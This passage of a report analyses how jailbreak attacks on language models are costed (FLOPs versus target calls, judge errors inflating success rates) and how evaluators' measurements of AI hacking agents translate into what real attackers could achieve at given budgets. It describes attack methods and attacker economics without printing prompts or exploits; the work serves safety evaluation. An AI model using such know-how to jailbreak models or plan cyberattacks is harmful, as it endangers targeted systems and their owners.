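| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Templates needed the least computation on every target. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also measured attacks in FLOPs and similarly found that prompting-based attacks tend to be more efficient than optimisation-based ones.

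Reaching 50% risk on the largest Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much compute as on the smallest with gradient-based search, but only 2.8 times as much with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater size protects a model well against gradient-based search but hardly at all against templates. The increases on JailbreakBench were almost the same, at 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold, although some of its requests come from HarmBench.

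### Are larger models harder to jailbreak?

Most of the 20-fold increase would have occurred even if the larger model were no better at refusing. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so it needs about 15 times as many FLOPs to process the same text. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves only about a 1.3-fold increase.

Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models. Which model was more robust depended on the number of responses per request. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 37% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and 20% against the much smaller Gemma 3 1B after 250 steps of gradient-based search. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 79% against Llama and 87% against Gemma. The two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the difference. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*,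 a study of classification tasks, found that larger models are not consistently more robust unless they have had explicit safety training.

The success rates after ten steps are better evidence of how model size affects resistance than the FLOP totals, because they don't depend on how much compute each step takes. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, success fell from 99% to 73% for gradient-based search and from 99% to 94% for templates. The larger model resisted gradient-based search better, but the 20-fold figure greatly exaggerates the difference.

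The 2.8-fold figure for templates has a different problem, which is that the reported compute totals are too small to include a judge reading as many tokens as the paper states. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per step, which takes 29 to 35 TFLOPs by the paper's formula. Yet the template attacks reached 50% risk on the Qwen2.5 models with totals of only 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, less than judging a single step would take. The totals must still include something besides the target, because ten responses of 320 tokens from the smallest model take only about 3 TFLOPs.

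The totals probably include the judge's compute, but for a shorter input. According to an appendix, the judge received at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the response. Judging a 500-token input would take 8 TFLOPs, nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for templates on the smallest model.

If the reported totals include the judge's compute, the template totals consist mostly of that compute, because the judge was the same size throughout. If judging takes 8 TFLOPs a step and each response has 250 tokens, a template step takes 8.25 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 11.5 on the largest. The reported totals would then correspond to about one step on the smallest model and two on the largest. The target model's own compute would have risen 28-fold, from 0.25 to about 7 TFLOPs, while the total rose only 2.8-fold. For gradient-based search, subtracting 8 TFLOPs of judging from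 the reported 20 would raise the increase to more than 30-fold.

This rough estimate removes most of the contrast between the two attacks. In both, the larger target would have processed at least about twice as much text as the smaller one, and its size would account for the rest of the difference. Separate totals for the target and the judge would settle the question.

Extra FLOPs also matter less to an attacker who doesn't pay for them directly. Gradient-based search requires the target's parameters, so the attacker has to run the target and pay for the hardware. Template attacks also work on hosted models, where the provider does the computation and the attacker pays the provider's price.

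Comparisons between models of the same size avoid most of these difficulties. On Tulu 3, the compute that template attacks needed to reach 50% risk halved between training on example answers and the final stage, while their success rate after ten steps rose from 50% to 90%. This is good evidence that the later training weakened the model's refusals. After extra safety training on Qwen3, rewriting and template attacks needed more compute, but gradient-based search needed less. "Not reached" in the table means only that ten steps were not enough, which is a short run for a method that Beyer and colleagues ran for 250.

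Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that making attacks expensive could protect a model even if they can still succeed. Boreiko and colleagues are more sceptical, because expensive attacks can make a model look safer than it is. They tested two filters that block unnatural text, using an attack adapted to each. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but its median cost was 4.5 times higher with one of them. An evaluator whose budget lay between the two costs would have wrongly concluded that the filter that was more expensive to attack gave better protection.

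An attacker may also be able to save compute by searching for attacks on a small model instead of the large target. Ehghaghi and colleagues took texts optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and used them against an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The texts succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further search on the small model added little.

### Giving every attack the same number of target calls

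*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) proposed a different standard, which gives every attack the same number of target calls and counts calls to the attacker's own model separately. A target call is one response requested from the model under attack. Refusals count toward the total, as do responses that an attack collects while preparing. The study covers 11 attacks that don't need the target's parameters, so it excludes gradient-based search.

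The number of calls can change which attack looks best. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rewriting attack succeeded on 60.5% of HarmBench requests within five calls, while random variation succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, the rewriting attack reached 91.5% and random variation reached 96.0%. Reporting only one of these budgets would have given a misleading comparison.

X leads by 34 requests out of 200 at five calls, but random variation leads by only nine at 100 calls. The average over five targets on JailbreakBench is better evidence for the reversal. The table also includes Y, the most successful rewriting attack.

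| Target calls allowed | Random variation | Rewriting attack X | Rewriting attack Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 68.8% | 65.4% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 99.4% |

Results vary widely around the average, depending on the target model. With 100 calls on HarmBench, X had a success rate of 85.0% on GPT-4o, compared with 54.5% for random variation. On gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, X reached only 22.5%, compared with 71.0% for random variation. A larger budget therefore doesn't favour random variation on every model.

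Some simple attacks did well at equal budgets. One set of eight templates succeeded on an average of 90.7% of HarmBench requests across the five targets, more than any rewriting attack except Y achieved with 100 calls. Its success rate stops rising after the eighth call because no templates are left to try. Another set of eight averaged only 24.1%. Counting calls leaves out the work of writing the templates, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

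Attacks that need few calls to the target model may need many calls to the attacker model. The next table shows what three rewriting attacks needed to reach 60% success against Llama 3.1 8B on JailbreakBench requests.

| Attack | Target calls allowed | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 16.6 |
| Y | 1 | 17.5 |
| Z | 13 | 7.1 |

Y makes so many attacker calls because it may rewrite a request several times before sending it to the target. A separate filter model checks each rewrite, and neither column counts those checks. The effectiveness of attacker calls also depends on the model used. Replacing the attacker's model with another of similar size raised one attack's average success on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%.

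### One FLOP total or separate counts?

He et al. object to combining all the resources an attack uses into one FLOP total. Outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, but they can count its responses. Calls to the target also aren't interchangeable with calls to the attacker's own model, because the provider limits requests to the target and may notice repeated attacks, whereas the attacker can use their own model freely. Two attacks with equal FLOPs may therefore expose the attacker to very different risks.

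Ehghaghi and colleagues object to counting queries because it treats all steps as equal, however much compute each one takes. The objection is strongest for gradient-based search, where one step runs the target model on 128 texts. They also argue that multiplying FLOPs by a suitable factor converts them into energy, hardware time or dollars without changing the ranking of attacks.

That last argument holds only if every FLOP has the same price. In an attack on a hosted model, the attacker pays the provider's price for the target and hardware costs for their own model. In the table above, Z makes up to 12 more target calls than Y, while Y makes 10.3 more attacker calls. If Z used all its target calls, Y would be cheaper whenever an attacker call cost less than about 1.2 times as much as a target call. The attacker's model in this experiment has 7 billion parameters and the target has 8 billion,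 so the two attacks would use about the same number of FLOPs if their calls were equally long. Against an expensive hosted model, Y could be much cheaper. Z often stops early, which makes it somewhat cheaper relative to Y.

A FLOP total measures how much computation an attack needs, which is useful for comparing methods on an open model or estimating the costs of an attacker who runs everything on their own hardware. A target-call curve shows how many times someone must query a hosted model before an attack succeeds. Neither measure shows how much money an attacker would spend.

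Separate counts are a better basis for a published comparison than a FLOP total. Readers can calculate the total from the counts if they know the model sizes and the number of tokens per call, but they can't recover the counts from the total. The uncertainty about the judge in *Risk Under Pressure* arises for this reason.

### How the judge's errors change the curves

Both studies stop an attack at the first response that the judge accepts. If the judge wrongly accepts a harmless response, the attack ends and counts as a success. This raises the target-call curve from that call onwards. On a risk-compute curve, it also reduces the average compute used, so the curve moves up and to the left. The model then looks easier to jailbreak, and jailbreaks appear to take less compute. If the judge wrongly rejects a harmful response, the attack continues to use its budget after it has succeeded.

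Like any imperfect verifier, a judge has more chances to err when an attack makes more tries. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of labelling each harmless response as harmful, an attack that never obtains a harmful response would still have a measured success rate of about 5% after five tries and 63% after 100. The effect would be smaller if the judge recognised every ordinary refusal, as real judges may, but attacks that make many tries would still benefit the most.

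Boreiko and colleagues compared six judge setups with human labels on 2,000 responses. The judges mislabeled 3% to 10% of harmless responses as harmful and 6% to 52% of harmful responses as harmless. The HarmBench judge agreed with the human labels 92% of the time.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much worse results on 6,642 responses that one judge had already accepted as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22%, although the paper prints 78% next to that number. The researchers then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Those judges were right only slightly more than half the time, and the HarmBench judge's accuracy fell to 45% in one setting. The results were worse partly because the sample left out obvious refusals, which judges easily recognise. These error rates therefore don't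 apply to all responses, but they show that one judge's acceptance is weak evidence that a response is harmful.

The paper corrects a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, random variation had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction could also undo the reversal in *Fair ASR*. With hypothetical precisions of 60% for random variation and 80% for X, their success rates at 100 calls would fall from 96.0% and 91.5% to 57.6% and 73.2%. The confidence intervals reported by He and colleagues reflect the choice of requests but not disagreement between judges, so they can't rule this out.

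Early stopping also makes the correction incomplete. If the judge wrongly accepts the third response, the attack stops without making its remaining 97 calls, some of which might have succeeded. The corrected rate counts that request as a failure, so it may be too low for a budget of 100 calls. Judging the stored responses again can't fix this, because the remaining responses were never generated.

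*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of accepted responses are actually harmful and the errors are independent, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three accepted responses is harmful. The extra calls count toward the attacker's budget only if the attacker would also need them to find a response that works.

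## How can an evaluator's budget be converted into a realistic attacker's?

An evaluator measures an agent's success rate with the evaluator's own money, software and test systems. Criminals and governments have different ones. An analyst who wants to know what a particular attacker could achieve has to convert the measured figures, in five steps:

1. Choose an attacker and estimate their total budget.
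2. Subtract fixed costs, such as tools, skill and access to a model.
3. Adjust the cost and success rate of an attempt for live systems and for the attacker's scaffold.
4. Limit the number of attempts to what the target's defences and the model's provider would allow.
5. Calculate the chance of success on one target, or the expected number of successes over many.

An attacker with a total budget M and fixed costs F who pays c per attempt can afford

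n = (M − F)/c

attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. If one target allows k tries and the attacker can afford them all, the chance of breaking into it is pass@k, or

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attacker who instead makes one attempt at each of n similar targets can expect n × p successes.

### How much money do attackers have?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on protecting a model's parameters from theft, sorts attackers into five tiers. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same definitions. Each tier describes a single operation and sets an upper limit on its budget. The last column below shows how many attempts at AISI's simulated network attack the whole budget would buy if each attempt used all 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $85.

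| Tier | Staff and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Attempts at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | 11 |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 117 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies | about 11,800 |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups | about 118,000 |
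| 5 | 1,000 leading specialists, years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | about 11.8 million |

AISI's published tests of this attack used ten attempts per model, which would cost at most $850 at that price. An amateur in the lowest tier could also afford ten attempts.

The definitions don't specify whether the budget has to cover the attackers' wages. If it does, a hundred people at $100,000 a year each would use up the fourth tier's $10 million and leave nothing for computation, while an unpaid hobbyist could spend the full $1,000 on computation.

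A government's budget for one operation is only a small part of its resources. RAND estimates that the leading countries can carry out fourth-tier operations more than 100 times a year, and they reuse their tools. RAND gives the hypothetical example of an attack on the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already owns one can reuse it at little extra cost, so charging the full price to every operation would overstate the cost of state attacks. Estimates for states are also the least certain. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what the three lower tiers could do than about the top two.

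### How much does skill cost?

Skill used to be a large fixed cost for attackers, because those without it had to learn to hack or hire someone who could. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that this cost has fallen sharply.

In an earlier RAND experiment, novices and more technical participants had eight hours to attempt a set of capture-the-flag exercises with chatbots running leading models from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. The researchers later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person had to step in only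 when a process froze.

The researchers operated the agent themselves in the second experiment, so it didn't directly test whether novices could. They infer that novices could because the prompts were simple, but they accept that some people would struggle to install and run the software. The exercises also had no active defenders. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same system, so attacking a fresh system might have cost more.

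The result is good evidence that attacking a passive, vulnerable system now takes little money or skill. However, a real attacker also has to choose targets, avoid identification and profit from the access, and the exercises measured none of these.

### How attempts differ outside the laboratory

An attacker may be able to improve on the evaluator's agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) studied how much an attacker could gain from a fixed amount of computation, used either to run attempts or to improve the agent beforehand. It covered five methods: repeating attempts, allowing more turns, rewriting the prompt after failures, training the model on its own successful attempts, and redesigning how the agent plans and uses tools.

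Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports tests of an AI agent on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises. Eight hours of computation on an H100, a widely used AI chip, improved the agent's performance by over 40% and cost less than $36. Rewriting the prompt showed the most potential.

Improving the agent can be a much better use of money than extra attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at $6 each and succeeds 1.7% of the time, the rate Irregular measured on its cryptography challenge, can expect 17 successes. Six more attempts would cost $36 and add 0.1 expected successes. If the $36 instead raised the success rate by 40%, to about 2.4%, it would add almost seven. But some of the gain on InterCode CTF may have come from repeating attempts, and an improvement on one set of exercises may not carry over to real systems.

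Other differences make an attacker's attempts more expensive or less successful. When agents in the tests by Wiz Research and Irregular had to find the vulnerable site themselves, each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

Evaluators may also have privileges that attackers lack, such as an account the model's provider has verified for security research. If the model refuses more hacking tasks on an ordinary account, an attacker would have to spend money on jailbreaks to reach the evaluator's success rate.

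### How many tries does an attacker get?

Attackers often run out of attempts before money, because a failed attack may lock an account, crash a server or alert a defender. Repeated attempts work best when a failure leaves the target unchanged. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* calls such environments non-stateful and recommends separate risk assessments for stateful ones, where earlier actions have lasting effects.

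A fixed limit of k tries is a simple way to represent this. A slightly more realistic model gives each failed attempt a probability d of detection, and assumes that detection ends the attack. If money is no constraint, the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

p/(p + d × (1 − p)).

With p = 1.7%, this gives 63% if defenders detect 1% of failures, 26% if they detect 5%, and 8% if they detect 20%. A larger budget raises these figures only if the attacker spends it on a better agent or better ways of hiding.

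The model's provider can also limit attempts by banning accounts, but this may only raise the attacker's costs. If it bans an account after 50 attempts on average, and a replacement costs $60, bans add $1.20 to the cost of each attempt. A ban is a stronger limit if the attacker can't get another account.

Rate limits matter if the attacker has a deadline. A thousand one-hour attempts would take six weeks one after another, or two days if the attacker could run 21 at a time.

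### A worked example

Suppose a professional hacker in RAND's second tier has $10,000. Accounts, rented servers and preparation cost $4,000, which leaves $6,000 for attempts. The evaluator measured a cost of $3.81 per attempt, which the analyst raises to $6 to cover hidden network connections and the work of checking results. At that price, the attacker can afford 1,000 attempts.

At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who makes one attempt at each of 1,000 similar targets can expect 17 successes, though chance would move the count anywhere between 9 and 25 about 95% of the time. If only 50 suitable targets exist, the attacker can try each one 20 times and expect to break into about 14.5 of them. But if the attacker wants one particular target that allows 20 tries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.983^20, or 29%. Those tries cost only $120, and the attacker has no use for the remaining $5,880.

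The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Affordable attempts | Expected successes, one try per target | Chance on one particular target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 17 | 29% |
| Total budget of $5,000 | 166 | 2.8 | 29% |
| Total budget of $20,000 | 2,666 | 45 | 29% |
| Fixed costs of $1,000 | 1,500 | 26 | 29% |
| $60 an attempt | 100 | 1.7 | 29% |
| Success rate of 0.85% | 1,000 | 8.5 | 16% |
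| Success rate of 3.4% | 1,000 | 34 | 50% |
| 5 tries allowed per target | 1,000 | 17 | 8% |
| 200 tries allowed per target | 1,000 | 17 | 97% |
| Only one target in ten has a usable flaw | 1,000 | 1.7 | 3% |

For an attacker with many targets, doubling the total budget multiplies the number of attempts by 2.7, because the fixed costs stay the same. None of the changes to budgets or prices affects an attacker with one target, whose chance of success depends on the success rate, the number of tries and whether the target has a flaw.

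Evaluators usually build a flaw into every exercise, which sets the share of vulnerable targets to 100%. A real attacker may spend part of the budget on targets that have no flaw, though one who can cheaply identify vulnerable systems in advance avoids most of this loss.

### How uncertain is the answer?

The success rate itself may be the largest uncertainty in the example. A rate of 1.7% could come from one success in 60 attempts, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 8.9%. Across that interval, the attacker's expected number of successes over 1,000 targets would range from 0.4 to 89, and the chance of success on one particular target would range from 1% to 85%. These ranges are wider than the effect of any single change in the table.

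Running more attempts would narrow the interval for the success rate. With 17 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would be about 1% to 2.7%, and at $3.81 per attempt the evaluator would spend $3,810. An evaluator who has run only a few dozen attempts will usually learn more from additional attempts than from refining the estimate of the attacker's budget.

Success rates can also differ widely between targets, even when the average is 1.7%. If each try had a 17% chance of success on one target in ten and no chance on the rest, at least one of 20 tries at a single randomly chosen target would succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 29% if every target had the same 1.7% chance.

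On the other hand, an attacker may need to succeed only once. If all 1,000 targets run the same software, the first working attack may work on the others with little change. The first success would take 59 attempts on average and cost about $353, but further successes could be almost free, so the estimate of 17 would be far too low.

### When is the estimate too low or too high?

Evaluators often have less time and computation than a determined attacker. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits. Axios also reports that larger hacking benchmarks are becoming too expensive to build because of the computation they use.

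An estimate may also be too low because the evaluator used a simple scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues describe the results from their general-purpose scaffold as a conservative lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve. A state could have a team spend months improving its agent. An evaluation also goes out of date as prices fall, because the same budget buys more attempts each year.

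Other features of evaluations make attackers look more capable than they are. Some evaluators tell an agent whether its answer is correct, provide working tools, and start it on a system that contains a known flaw and has no defenders. In hacking, the feedback is the least serious of these, because attackers can usually tell when they have gained access to a system. It matters more in chemistry or biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

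These errors may not cancel out. A novice may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's scaffold, so the measured success rate may be too high for them. A state may have a better scaffold and more computation, so the same rate may be too low. An analyst should therefore adjust the success rate separately for each type of attacker, instead of applying one safety margin to all of them.

Open-weight models remove several limits on attackers. Nobody can ban an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware, and the attacker can train it to stop refusing requests. At the prices AISI reported, $6,000 would pay for about 5,000 full-length attempts at the simulated network attack with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 70 with Claude Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek V4-Pro can complete the attack at all.

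Running a model privately also avoids the provider's profit margin, but it isn't always cheaper. A provider keeps its hardware busy by processing many customers' requests together, while an attacker who rents a chip pays for it even when it's idle.

### What do policies require?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring such a conversion. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 says that developers who sign the code must use evaluation methods that match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. They can adapt measures such as test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

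The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also calls for evaluations to be a reasonable guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Developers can help show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. An analyst needs the same information to adjust the cost and success rate of an attempt.

The chapter defines one type of attacker, "non-state external threats", as the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with major existing infrastructure who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. This is almost the same as RAND's third tier, but without the insiders. The definition describes attackers that developers must protect their models from, so it doesn't set a budget for testing what people could do with a model.

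According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists an intention to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities. This intention is a weaker basis for converting budgets than the EU requirement, because it isn't tied to a particular attacker. A developer could test thoroughly for what an amateur could achieve with the model and still underestimate what a state could.

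System cards, the reports that accompany new models, sometimes contain the necessary figures. Irregular notes that the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the success rate, the average cost of an attempt and the average cost of a successful attempt on CyberGym, a test of finding and reproducing software vulnerabilities. An update to the GPT-5.2 card gives the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

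An attacker with many targets can expect a number of successes equal to the money left after fixed costs divided by the cost per success. For a single target that allows few tries, the success rate per attempt also matters. A cost of $350 per success could mean a 1.7% chance at $6 an attempt or a 50% chance at $175, and 20 tries are far more likely to produce a success in the second case. Reports should therefore include the success rate, the number of attempts and the token limit as well as the cost.

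### Can a large inference budget make a small model dangerous?

Some laws require extra oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 FLOPs in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a Californian law. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that inference compute weakens such thresholds, because a user can improve a smaller model's performance by running it with more compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs might perform like one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute.

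Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI that a tenfold increase in inference compute can be worth a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute. If this rate held, a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would be worth an 81- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. The model in his example would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^28 FLOPs. It would exceed the EU's threshold in either case, but might not reach California's.

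The argument is strongest for someone with only a few important tasks. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using 100,000 times as much computation costs $1,000. A company that answers a million questions a day could not afford that for every answer, but an attacker with $10,000 could do it ten times. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make stolen or open-weight models less useful to anyone who wants to run them at large scale, but to increase some risks of misuse, such as obtaining information about chemical or biological weapons.

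Ord himself cautions that current methods often stop improving after the budget has grown by a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past that point takes substantial research and engineering. An attacker therefore can't assume that a 10,000-fold increase in spending will bring the full gain. Models above the threshold also benefit from extra inference compute, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute.

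Redwood Research points out that inference compute use is growing partly because models are taking on larger tasks. This growth therefore doesn't by itself show that a smaller model could catch up by using more compute on the same task.

Ord concludes that training-compute thresholds can remain useful, but that regulators should also assess what a model can do with a large inference budget. He considers a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOPs, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute. This would cover more of the relevant models but complicate the rules. Another option is to regulate by measured capability, which the EU's AI Act permits. Capability tests need a budget too, so regulators would have to choose which attacker's budget to test with.

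### Should safety claims cover budgets that nobody tested?

In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Cerruti proposed that evaluators estimate how a model would behave at larger budgets than they test. A model that appears safe in a limited test may fail against someone who generates many versions of a prompt, uses other models to improve them, and spends more on the most promising ones. Cerruti argues that attackers will make this effort when the reward justifies the cost. A safety claim should therefore specify the budget, attacker strategy and deployment conditions it applies to.

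If an agent has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt, an evaluator who runs ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker with $6,000 to spend at $85 an attempt could make 70 attempts and would have about a 50% chance of at least one success. The evaluator's ten failures are consistent with a 1% success rate but don't establish it.

Projecting to longer attempts is much less reliable than projecting to more attempts. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens. With 1 billion tokens, it would succeed 53% of the time if each doubling continued to add 5.4 percentage points, but still only 30% if the curve levelled off at 50 million. When an agent has never succeeded, its success-budget curve is flat at zero and can't be used to predict when success might begin. Counting completed steps gives some earlier warning, but a model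 can also stall partway through.

Projections also need data that may be expensive to collect. Testing four attack strategies under three sets of deployment conditions, with ten $85 attempts per combination, would cost $10,200 for a single task.

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recommended evaluating models with curves of performance against compute. He also recommended updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets. Measured curves avoid the risk of extrapolation but are informative only up to the largest budget tested.

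Cerruti's proposal to label safety claims is easier to adopt than the projections, because evaluators already have the information it requires. For example, a label might read "no successes in ten attempts of 100 million tokens, on a system without defenders, using a verified account". An analyst could use this to work out how many more attempts a particular attacker could afford, and to adjust for a defended system or an unverified account. The analyst could do neither with the statement "the model could not complete the attack".
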